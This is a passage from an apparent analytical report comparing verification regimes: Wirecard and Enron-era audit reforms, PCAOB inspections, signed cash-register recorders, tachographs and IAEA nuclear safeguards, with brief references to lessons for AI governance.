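More than a decade later, another German company, Wirecard, was found to have invented business in Asia. Its auditor, EY, then lost Commerzbank, the asset manager DWS and the state development bank KfW as clients. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied to the accounting scholar Mark Nelson, who wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it further. They thought doing nothing was riskier. The German cases support them to the extent that one large firm's well-publicised loss of clients did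 not prevent a similar failure at another.

The official penalties over Wirecard were small. In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000, about 5% of the nearly €10 million it had earned from auditing the company over a decade. APAS also barred the firm for two years from new audits of companies "of public interest", which include listed companies, but let it renew existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. If the ban ran from the announcement, it ended in April 2025. Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of between €23,000 and €300,000, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*. According to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023), APAS did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, a question that matters greatly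 for the civil claims.

Those claims could cost far more. Wirecard's insolvency administrator is seeking €1.5 billion from EY. In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered the firm to give him access to its audit files, including internal working papers. It also ruled that he had asked too late for the files from 2014 and 2015. The judgment, reprinted in WPK Magazin (2026), cites an investigating auditor who found "severe failings" and could not understand how EY had passed the 2016 accounts.

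Shareholders have had less success. About 50,000 of them claimed €8.5 billion from Wirecard's estate, which is worth only about €650 million. In November 2025 the Federal Court ranked them behind the other creditors, who are owed far more than the estate contains, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. EY is solvent, which makes it the obvious party to sue, but a Bavarian court ruled in February 2025 that investors could not pursue the auditor in their joint test case (BayObLG, *Verfahren nach dem Kapitalanleger-Musterverfahrensgesetz*, 2025). The Federal Court confirmed this in October 2026 (Knauth, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). The test case covers only false information given to the market, and Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts. Investors can still sue EY separately for auditing badly. The criminal verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, is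 due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

Germany has since raised the cap on damages for negligent audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. Auditors there may still wait six years or more to learn how much a careless audit will cost them.

### Banning most consulting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act stopped auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, computer systems for financial data, valuations, internal auditing and several other services. Auditors may still give a client tax advice if the client's board approves.

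The evidence that consulting had corrupted audits is mixed. Companies first had to disclose their audit and non-audit fees in 2001. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson studied about 3,000 of these disclosures in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002). They found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit work were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, and made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits. Other researchers found that this result depended heavily on how the fees and adjustments were measured. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a financially distressed company might not survive the year.

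In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar ones that did not. They found no clear link between corrections and computer systems or internal auditing work, two of the services that Congress banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. In *Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Clive Lennox found that when the PCAOB restricted some tax services in 2006, the affected companies' audits did not improve relative to others.

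These studies measure averages across thousands of companies, so they cannot rule out a few disastrous cases like Enron. But they suggest the ban solved a smaller problem than Congress believed. Even without any consulting work, Andersen would have earned $25 million a year from auditing Enron and would not have wanted to lose it.

### Rotating partners and firms

American law also makes the lead partner on an audit hand over to a colleague after five years. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), by Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, uses confidential PCAOB data to follow the audit partners of many listed companies. On average, audits did not get worse as a partner's term went on, and a new partner brought little improvement.

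Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found a benefit from rotating partners in China, where they could see the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014) reports that these corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. The departing partner presumably knew that a successor would soon read the file. But a new partner inherits the firm's earlier decisions and its wish to keep the client. Five different EY partners signed Wirecard's accounts in five years, and none of them exposed the missing cash.

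Changing the whole audit firm should do more, at least in theory. The PCAOB proposed requiring this in 2011. Moore and Bazerman (2012), in *How can we prevent another Enron or worse*, urged the board to adopt the requirement and complained that most of the investors who would benefit never attended its discussions. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a requirement, and the PCAOB dropped the plan soon afterwards, much as the theory of issue cycles would predict.

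Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years since the 1970s. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), by Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues, found that outgoing auditors there charged about 7% more than normal in their final year, apparently without doing more work. Their successors charged 16% less at first, although they worked longer hours, and later raised their fees by more than the discount. Profit figures were less reliable in a new auditor's first three years than later. Parmalat changed its main auditor under this rule in 1999, but the old firm kept auditing the offshore subsidiary that claimed to have the €4 billion.

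Since 2016, the European Union has generally required companies to change auditors after ten years, though countries could allow longer. Even a strict ten-year limit would have left EY at Wirecard until about 2019, four years after the false escrow accounts first appeared. Companies also still choose their next auditor under rotation, unlike under the random assignment tried in Gujarat and in Italian municipalities.

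### Audit committees

Sarbanes-Oxley also took the choice of auditor away from managers. A committee of directors who do not work for the company must now appoint the auditor, set its fee and supervise it.

April Klein studied 692 annual reports from large American companies in the early 1990s for *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (2002). Companies whose audit committees were more independent made smaller unexplained adjustments to their profits. The committees may not be the cause, since well-run companies may choose more independent directors. Enron's audit committee was also made up of outside directors, and its chairman was a former professor of accounting at Stanford.

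The law may also have changed who formally chooses the auditor more than who does so in practice. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors said that audit committees had become more active and expert, but several reported that managers still drove the decision to hire or dismiss an auditor. Committee members are also directors of the audited company, so they have something to lose if the auditor finds a scandal.

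### Auditors open and closed to inspection

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a passing review at the end of 2001, weeks after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt. Inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) replaced these reviews for auditors of listed companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

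It is hard to measure what this achieved in the United States, because the law covered every auditor of listed companies and came with many other reforms. Foreign auditors provide a better comparison. A foreign company with shares listed in New York needs an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but the board can inspect that auditor only if the auditor's home government agrees. For years China and several European countries refused. Among companies under the same American rules, the PCAOB could therefore inspect some auditors and not others, for diplomatic reasons that had little to do with the quality of any particular audit.

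Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) used this difference to compare the two groups of auditors before and after inspections began. Auditors open to inspection became more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients manipulated profits less. The two groups had not differed in these ways beforehand, which makes it less likely that the open countries simply had better auditors. The comparison is weaker than Gujarat's randomised experiment because countries can change for other reasons at the same time, but it is much stronger than a before-and-after study without a comparison group.

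The KPMG scandal raises the possibility that auditors improve only the files that inspectors will read. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?* (2017), by Simon Yu Kit Fung, K. K. Raman and Xindong Zhu, tested a similar possibility using companies without an American listing, whose audits the PCAOB has no power to examine. Foreign audit firms that had been inspected did better work for these clients too, which suggests that they had changed their general methods.

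China agreed to let American inspectors examine its auditors in 2022, after Congress threatened to ban Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if it kept refusing. The PCAOB first examined eight audits, by KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. Across all the firms it inspected that year, it found them in about 40% of the audits it examined. Eight audits is a very small sample, and inspectors deliberately choose risky ones. The board said it often finds high rates at a first inspection, which is consistent with auditors working less carefully when no one can check their work.

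Studies within the United States support the same conclusion. DeFond and Lennox's *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the reforms, and that they were on average worse than the firms that stayed. Their *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) compared the same firms in different years. After inspectors criticised more of a firm's work on financial controls, it judged more clients' controls ineffective, including those of clients whose accounts really were wrong. It also raised its fees, so companies paid for part of the improvement.

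Inspectors check only a sample of an auditor's work, so they will miss many bad audits. German regulators had the power to inspect EY throughout the years it audited Wirecard. An inspector who reads the working papers can see that a bank confirmation is missing, but a forged confirmation looks much like a real one. To do the equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, the inspector would write to the bank.

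### The American regulator in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision because it did not qualify for the budget reconciliation procedure. The board's chair left in July at the request of the SEC's new leadership, and the board postponed a major new standard on how accounting firms control the quality of their own work.

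Demetrios Logothetis, a former EY partner, became PCAOB chair in 2026 and set out plans to overhaul the inspections and that standard (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the board was restructuring several offices and preparing to close the one that represented investors (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). By November it had updated its plans for new rules after consulting the public on them for the first time (Prickett (2026), *PCAOB publishes agendas for setting standards and rules following first public consultation*). It has also created five specialist enforcement units to strengthen its investigations of misconduct (Prickett (2026), *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

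Inspection results have improved. The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest American firms. According to *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026), the six largest firms improved again in the reports published in August 2026. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the 2025 inspections showed continued improvement across a broad range of firms.

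Auditors may well be doing better work, but the deficiency rate also depends on which audits the inspectors choose and how strictly they judge them, and both could change under new leadership. KPMG's results improved in 2016 too. A count of companies that later had to correct accounts their auditors had approved would be a useful second measurement, although it takes years to collect and misses false accounts that nobody discovers.

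## Sealed recorders in cash registers and lorries

A tax authority cannot read the records of every restaurant and hairdresser the way an inspectorate can read the working papers of a few large accounting firms, and transport inspectors deal with lorries that may be in another country by the evening. Governments have therefore required protected recorders inside equipment that businesses own. A small module in a cash register records sales, and a tachograph in a lorry records how long the driver has been driving.

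### How sales disappear from a till

Shops and restaurants work out their taxes from the sales in their own tills. An owner can hide cash sales by not ringing them up, but then has no reliable way to know how much the staff have taken. Sales suppression software removes this drawback because staff still ring up every sale. The customer may get a correct receipt, but the software later deletes or reduces some of the sales and adjusts the totals to match.

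The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development warned tax authorities about such programs in *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013). Some are "phantomware", a hidden function in the till's own software. Others are "zappers", separate programs that someone runs on the till and then removes, so an inspector may find nothing unusual. Comparing the till with the accounts does not help either, because the accounts come from the altered record.

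### What a signed sequence can prove

The countermeasure is a module that records each sale as the till processes it, before anyone can change it. The module gives the sale the next number in a sequence and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The secret key stays inside the module, so the till's owner cannot sign anything without the module. In the strongest designs, each signature also covers the previous one.

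Here are five sales from an imaginary café, with invented two-character signatures in place of the long ones that real modules produce.

| Number | Sale | Previous signature | New signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Coffee, €3 | H4 | K2 |
| 102 | Lunch, €14 | K2 | P9 |
| 103 | Dinner, €60 | P9 | D7 |
| 104 | Wine, €25 | D7 | M8 |
| 105 | Cake, €5 | M8 | T1 |

If the owner deletes the dinner, the numbers jump from 102 to 104, and the wine's entry refers to a signature, D7, that is no longer in the record. Renumbering the wine as 103 would make its own signature invalid, because the module signed the number along with the price. If the owner instead changes the dinner from €60 to €10, D7 no longer matches the entry. The owner could ring up a new dinner at €10, but the module would number it 106 and link it to T1.

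Deleting the most recent sales is harder to detect. Without the wine and the cake, the remaining three entries are still in order and their signatures are valid. An inspector can find the gap by reading the module's counter, which stands at 105, or by buying a coffee. The coffee receipt will be numbered 106, and the two sales before it will be missing from the record. A customer who kept the receipt for the wine could also prove that sale 104 took place.

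The owner can still delete records, but the module makes tampering evident for sales that reach it. Suppose a sixth customer pays €40 in cash and the waiter puts the money in the drawer without ringing it up. The module still holds only the five entries in the table, and they pass every check. To find the unrecorded sale, an inspector needs evidence from outside the till, such as a count of customers, a test purchase or a count of the cash. Signed readings from AI chips would have the same limitation, since they could not show work done on an undeclared chip.

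### Three national designs

Québec, Sweden and Germany all require a protected recorder, but they differ in who must have one and when the tax authority sees the data.

| | Québec | Sweden | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2011 | January 2010 | 2020 |
| Who needs one | Restaurants, and later bars | Most businesses that take cash or cards from customers | Businesses that choose to use an electronic till |
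| Recorder | Sealed microcomputer, now giving way to certified software | Certified control unit or control system | Certified technical security device |
| Where the data go | To the tax authority | They stay with the business until an inspector asks | They stay with the business until an inspector asks |

Québec's sales recording module was a microcomputer with a security seal, connected to the till and the receipt printer, according to Global News. By early 2013 restaurateurs had installed nearly 33,000 of them. The province has since moved to certified software that sends sales details to the tax authority, as Revenu Québec's *Summary of the Exemption Granted by the Minister Respecting Restaurant Establishments* (2025) explains. Once a sale has reached the authority's computers, the restaurant can no longer delete it or claim to have lost the record.

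In Sweden, the maker of a till only has to declare that it meets the rules, but an independent body must certify the control unit. Outsiders therefore have to examine only one small component closely, and manufacturers remain free to change the rest. The Swedish tax agency's rules also allow a control system in place of the separate unit (Skatteverket, 2020). The maximum fee for a first breach is low, at 12,500 kronor, and doubles if the business breaks the rules again within a year.

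The German device signs transactions and numbers them with a counter, so that gaps show. Austria's system links each signature to the previous receipt, as in the café example. The association of German chambers of commerce says that German businesses must also issue receipts and register their tills with the tax office (DIHK, 2025). But German law has not required them to own an electronic till. A business can keep its takings in an open cash drawer and add them up by hand, in which case no security device records its sales.

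### Whether businesses reported more sales

The best European evidence comes from Sweden, where businesses registered their first tills in different months. In Skatteverket's *Krav på kassaregister* (2013), the economist Per Engström used this difference in timing to separate the effect of the till from general changes in the economy. Among businesses that filed VAT returns monthly, reported turnover rose by about 5% on average in the month after registration. Among the mostly smaller businesses that filed quarterly, it rose by about 7%.

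Part of the increase soon faded. Some owners may have found other ways to hide sales. Others may have raised prices once they had to pay the full tax, and then lost customers. Skatteverket judged that a gain of at least 1% of turnover would last, worth about 3 billion kronor a year in tax. It based this partly on reading a graph, because the statistical model could not separate lasting honesty from a temporary change. The analysis also left out about a third of the businesses, because they had not reported sales continuously for a year before and after registering. If these less stable businesses had cheated more, the true effect would be larger.

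Before 2010, till suppliers that refused to offer cheating functions struggled to compete. After the reform, demand for those functions practically vanished, according to the agency.

A later study, *Införandet av krav på kassaregister och Skatteverkets kassaregisterbesök* (Angelov and Bolin, 2022), found no sign of the reform in industry-wide figures. It compared restaurants and hairdressers, which needed the new tills, with taxi firms, which were exempt. Restaurants' and hairdressers' turnover did not grow faster than expected when the rule began. The researchers, who work for the tax agency, warn that this does not measure the rule's effect. They could not tell which businesses had a till because the agency had deleted its records from 2010, and the financial crisis may have hit some trades harder than others. A lasting gain of 1% would be very hard to see in such data.

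At the end of 2012, Skatteverket inspectors visited about 900 randomly chosen businesses with certified tills and counted customers or made test purchases. About 12% of the businesses failed to ring up every sale the inspectors saw, and 9% of observed purchases were missing from the tills. Hairdressers left out 14% of purchases and restaurants 9%. Most of these sales had presumably never reached the control unit, in which case its records would have shown no sign of them.

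The agency's till inspections do not seem to have made businesses more honest for long. Angelov and Bolin found that reported turnover rose in the month of an inspection and slightly in the month after, then stayed below its earlier level for much of the following year. The fall may be a statistical artefact, because inspectors did not choose businesses at random, but the study found no sign of a lasting improvement.

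The low fee may be part of the reason. In 2019 inspectors visited about 7.3% of businesses with tills. If inspections always caught cheating, the expected fee for a business that cheated would be 0.073 × 12,500, or about 910 kronor a year. VAT on these sales averages around 20%, so a business that hid more than about 4,600 kronor of sales a year would save more than that in VAT alone. This calculation leaves out the full audit and much larger tax bill that an inspection can lead to.

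The figures from Québec are larger but lack a comparison group. Revenu Québec's *A $160 million increase in self-assessed revenues* (2013) attributes a first-year increase of that amount, in Canadian dollars, to the modules. The province had estimated its earlier losses at $420 million a year from restaurants and $76 million from bars, and has since recovered more than $2.5 billion from restaurants, according to Revenu Québec's *Tax Evasion in the Restaurant Sector*. Inflation and growth in the restaurant trade may account for some of the first-year increase. Restaurants also faced new billing rules, fines and a public tip line at the same time, so the modules cannot account for all of the rest.

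### German tills that nobody checks

The German government told members of parliament in January 2026 that it cannot estimate how much extra tax the security device has brought in, because tax evasion happens in secret (Deutscher Bundestag, *Erfassung elektronischer Aufzeichnungssysteme mit Technischer Sicherheitseinrichtung nach § 146a der Abgabenordnung*, 2026). Evasion is secret in Sweden too, but researchers there could make an estimate because they knew when each business had registered its till.

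Unannounced inspections of German tills rose from 6,536 in 2020 to 19,080 in 2024, but the federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, considered the number far too low in its report of May 2025. The roughly 15,000 inspections in 2023 were 8% of the target. Meeting the target would have meant inspecting 2.4% of businesses a year, or each business about once every 42 years, while a typical German company lasts eight to ten years. At the 2023 rate, the average wait would be more than 500 years, although the count of businesses includes many that rarely handle cash.

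Some inspections were also superficial. In certain states, officials did a "light" version, noting what equipment was on the premises without checking receipts or downloading data. Such a visit can establish that a business has a security device, but not whether there are gaps in the sequence.

In June 2026, the German finance ministry (Bundesministerium der Finanzen) proposed a draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht, zur Bekämpfung von Steuerhinterziehung*, that would make electronic tills compulsory for businesses with annual turnover above €100,000. Anyone who used or sold software for manipulating a till could go to prison for up to five years. The offence would include software that exploits the weak point of any signed record by keeping sales from reaching the security device.

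The same draft would weaken another check, the paper receipt, which gives the customer a copy of the record that the owner cannot alter, though most customers throw it away. Businesses would no longer have to give receipts for sales of €30 or less, a limit that covers most purchases in a bakery or café. At a later stage they would have to provide electronic receipts instead. The ministry expects the whole package to save businesses about €89 million a year, mainly through the move away from paper.

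### Sales machines in lower-income countries

Tax authorities in poorer countries have fewer inspectors and rely more on such machines. A second OECD report drew on the experience of 21 countries, including several developing ones. According to an announcement reprinted by IBET (2017), a Brazilian tax institute, its main results were a 20% increase in VAT collected on sales in Rwanda and a 15% increase in VAT revenue from the affected trades in Hungary. Governments supplied these figures, and a simple before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of economic growth and any other tax reforms of the period.

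Studies in Ethiopia followed individual firms as they adopted electronic sales machines. Merima Ali, Abdulaziz Shifa and colleagues, in *Building Fiscal Capacity in Developing Countries* (2021), found that firms paid substantially more tax afterwards. But the machines record only sales, and tax on profits also depends on costs. Giulia Mascagni, Andualem Mengistu and Firew Woldeyes, in *Can ICTs Increase Tax Compliance?* (2021), found that firms reported higher costs along with their higher sales, which offset part of the gain in tax on profits. Some of these costs may have been real ones that firms had previously left out to match their understated sales, and others may have been invented.

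### Paying customers to ask for receipts

The Brazilian state of São Paulo tackled unrecorded sales by giving customers a reason to get them recorded. Under its Nota Fiscal Paulista programme, which began in 2007, customers who gave their tax number when they paid received a share of the tax that the shop handed over, and tickets for a monthly lottery. The shop had to report the receipt to the state, and customers could check online whether it had done so and file a complaint if the receipt was missing.

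In *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019), Joana Naritomi compared retailers, whose customers could claim the rewards, with wholesalers, whose customers were mostly other businesses. The programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21% over four years. Firms also reported higher expenses, as in Ethiopia, but the state still collected about 9% more tax after paying for the rewards. A firm's reported sales increased after a customer first complained about it.

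The programme works because a shop needs its customers' cooperation to hide sales and cannot tell which of them will check. Each customer can independently check the shop's record, at a much lower cost than an inspector. However, the shop can offer a discount to customers who go without a receipt, and if the discount is worth more than the reward, both gain from hiding the sale. The method also needs many outsiders who see individual transactions, which many regulated activities, including work inside a data centre, do not have.

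Card payments provide a similar check automatically, because the bank records each one. In March 2026 Skatteverket asked for a broad review of Sweden's till rules, citing their cost to businesses and the effect of digital payments on trades that used to depend on cash.

### The tachograph

In the European Union, a lorry driver may normally drive for nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. These limits exist because tired drivers cause accidents. A haulier can deliver more goods with the same lorry and driver by exceeding the limits, and drivers may want the extra pay or to get home.

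The tachograph measures driving time from the vehicle's movement. A sensor on the gearbox sends pulses to a recorder in the cab, which converts them into speed and distance using a calibration factor. The recorder stores the result in its own memory and on the driver's smart card. When an inspector or the haulier downloads the data, the recorder signs them, so later changes to the file are detectable.

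Only approved workshops may install and calibrate tachographs. The workshops seal the connections, inspect the equipment at least every two years and use their own card, which leaves a record of who changed the settings. The haulier usually chooses and pays the workshop, so a dishonest workshop can gain customers in the same way as a lenient auditor.

The weak point is the sensor. If somebody tampers with it to stop it registering movement, the recorder will log a moving lorry as parked and the driver as resting. The record's signature will still be valid, because nobody has altered the data since the recorder stored them. Older digital tachographs encrypted the sensor's messages, but encryption protects a message only after the sensor has produced it. American power stations have a similar weak point in the tube that carries gas to the analyser.

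### A second motion signal

In response, European rules have since 2012 required new tachographs to compare the gearbox sensor with another source of information about movement, such as the wheel-speed sensors that the brakes use. If the wheels are turning while the gearbox sensor registers no movement, the recorder logs a "motion conflict", which an inspector can read later.

Smart tachographs, which new lorries have had since 2019, also record the lorry's satellite position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. Suppose a driver's record shows a nine-hour rest that began in Lyon, and the next recorded position is in Barcelona, more than 600 km away. Either the lorry moved during the supposed rest or somebody interfered with the record. The second version of the device also records the position at each border crossing and wherever the driver loads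 or unloads.

A lorry's signals can conflict without any fraud, because a lorry on a ferry or a train changes position without turning its wheels, and satellite receivers lose their signal in tunnels. Matching signals could also be false, since they all come from equipment on a vehicle that the haulier controls, and someone with enough skill could try to falsify them together. That is harder than disabling one sensor, and any mistake leaves an inconsistency in the log. Toll records and fuel receipts give inspectors a check from outside the vehicle. They can also help when a driver has borrowed a colleague's card, so that the lorry's movements are recorded correctly but under the wrong name.

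The newest version has reached most of the international fleet only recently. According to EU Reporter, new lorries have had it since August 2023. Vehicles on international routes had to replace older types by the end of 2024, and the first smart version by 18 August 2025. Vans above 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders have needed it since 1 July 2026. The 2.5 tonnes can include the weight of a trailer, according to the transport news site trans.iNFO (2026).

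### Checks at the roadside

EU countries must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work, partly at the roadside and partly at companies' premises. The second-version tachograph helps inspectors choose which lorries to stop. As a lorry passes, its tachograph transmits a short list of warning signs by radio, such as a motion conflict, a power interruption or a missing driver card. Inspectors must stop and examine the vehicle before they may fine anyone.

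In the first week of May 2026, inspectors from 21 countries checked 556 vehicles in a joint campaign, according to the European Labour Authority's *556 vehicles inspected during ELA action week on road transport* (2026). Inspectors in another joint campaign used the remote readers, and the Authority listed manipulation, driving without a card and faulty calibration among the tachograph offences they found. Officers in Germany discovered a complex manipulation device in one lorry, trans.iNFO reports. They banned the lorry from the road until the owner had fixed the tachograph, and the owner had to pay a security deposit of €30,000.

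Such campaigns cannot show how common manipulation is across Europe. Inspectors stop lorries that look suspicious, so the share they catch will be higher than the share in the whole fleet. But a device that keeps all the signals consistent triggers no warning, so a lorry carrying one is less likely to be stopped. A random sample with a thorough examination of each vehicle, like the Swedish check of 900 businesses, would give a better estimate.

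## Seals, cameras and material accounts in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, checks that countries are not using civilian nuclear material for weapons. The operator in nuclear safeguards is a national government, and the IAEA cannot fine it or stop its operations, whereas a tax office can fine a café with a dishonest till and the police can take a lorry off the road. If inspectors cannot confirm that a country's civilian material is not being used for weapons, they report to a board of 35 governments, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

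Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and to accept IAEA inspections. The inspectors focus on uranium and plutonium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that obtaining these materials in a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both materials are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

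Each state declares the type, quantity, location and form (such as pellets, powder or gas) of the nuclear material at every plant, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). The state also submits each plant's design, which inspectors compare with the building itself.

### The material balance

Ordinary chemical processing neither creates nor destroys plutonium, so whatever enters a plant must either leave it or still be there. Inspectors check this with one equation:

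material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a fuel factory begins the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg. It should have 450 kg left. The staff measure 447 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes or have gone out with the waste, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

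The IAEA judges losses of nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. The IAEA Bulletin puts this at 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that makes the material usable in a weapon, and the agency aims to detect a loss of that much within a month. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's advisers proposed numerical goals in 1977 for the chances of detection and of false alarm, but as provisional guidelines for planning inspections rather than as requirements.

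Whether a 3 kg shortfall is suspicious depends on how accurately the factory measures. If the combined error of all its measurements has a standard deviation of 2 kg, about one balance in 15 will come out at least 3 kg short even when no material is missing. An inspector who raised the alarm each time would soon lose credibility.

The problem is much worse at a large plant. Such a plant might separate 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, with a standard deviation of 1% of that amount, or 80 kg, in its material accounts. To keep false alarms to 5% of years without a loss, the inspector could raise the alarm only when more than about 132 kg appeared to be missing. A real loss of 8 kg, enough for a bomb, would increase the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss would have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Detecting a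 loss of 8 kg equally reliably would require reducing the standard deviation to about 0.03% of the plutonium separated each year.

A monthly balance makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the error shrinks in proportion to the amount handled, the loss that inspectors would detect 95% of the time falls from 263 kg to about 22 kg. But a thief who takes less than a kilogram a month could still escape detection, and a scale that always reads slightly low will repeat its error in every balance. Frequent balances are also expensive, because the plant may have to stop and clean out its equipment to measure what is inside.

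Critics conclude that some plants are too large to safeguard. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that governments should forbid commercial plants that handle large flows of weapon-usable plutonium unless there are highly credible assurances against diversion. The arithmetic supports the critics on the material balance alone, but the IAEA also takes its own measurements and uses seals and cameras.

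### Inspectors' own samples

A state that falsifies its figures can make its material accounts balance exactly. It might remove 8 kg of plutonium and record the empty container as full. Inspectors therefore choose some containers at random and measure them again.

A state that wants 25 kg of uranium-235 from a store of 100 cylinders, each holding 2.5 kg, could empty ten of them. An inspector who tests 20 cylinders at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones, and a quick radiation reading would expose it. The state could instead take a tenth of the material from every cylinder. Every cylinder the inspector tests would then be short, but detecting the 10% difference would require a more precise instrument. Inspectors guard against both methods by taking quick readings of many items and sending small samples from a few for laboratory analysis.

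Inspectors also compare their readings with the operator's, item by item. As with petrol pumps, errors that nearly all favour the operator are suspicious even if each one is small. If the operator's figure is nearly always higher, the operator may be reporting material the plant no longer has.

### Seals and cameras

Inspectors cannot remeasure everything on every visit, so once they have measured a container, they can seal it and check the seal next time. Between visits, cameras cover doors, cranes and storage pools, taking pictures often enough to catch anyone moving a heavy container. The aim is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item is still what it was when an inspector last measured it.

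The IAEA's traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes a loop of wire. Before issuing it, technicians record the unique marks inside the cap. At a later visit an inspector cuts the seal off, fits a new one and sends the old one to Vienna, where technicians compare the marks with their record. A forged seal with the right number on the outside would have the wrong marks on the inside. Inspectors can check some newer seals, which use optical fibres or electronic logs, without removing them.

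Once a seal is broken, the agency can no longer vouch for the contents, but this does not mean that anyone took something. A forklift truck may have hit the seal, or a worker may have cut it in an emergency. The remedy is to measure the contents again. If the result matches the earlier figure, the inspector fits a new seal and the account continues.

An intact seal shows at most that nobody opened the container by the route the seal protects, not that the contents were correct when the inspector applied it. Testers have also found that people can open and reclose many ordinary seals without leaving obvious traces.

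The usual reply is that safeguards combine seals with other checks. Someone stealing uranium from a sealed cylinder would have to reclose the seal well enough to pass examination at the laboratory in Vienna, avoid the camera, and make sure the cylinder still gave the right reading if an inspector selected it for measurement. If these three checks were independent and each had an even chance of catching the theft, the thief would escape all three one time in eight. Unlike the specialists in Trujillo's experiment with altered packages, the laboratory also has a record of how that particular seal looked when it was new.

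But the checks are not fully independent of each other. A government controls the building and the inspectors' visas, so it can stop all the checks at once.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Until the 1990s inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, the research centre where the IAEA had been regularly checking Iraq's declared reactor fuel. The accounts for the declared material could balance and the seals could be intact without revealing anything about the buildings next door, just as signed till records don't reveal a sale that was never rung up.

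Baker notes that the old system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, and that Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. In every case, others discovered the weapons programme or the state abandoned it before it produced a weapon.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to adopt. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997. A state that adopts it must declare more, including certain non-nuclear buildings near its nuclear ones, and inspectors can visit suspicious places with much less political difficulty. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took such samples at three places in Iran. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) reports that the samples indicated that nuclear material and contaminated equipment from work abandoned in the early 2000s had been there. Traces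 can therefore expose a false declaration more than 15 years after the work stopped.

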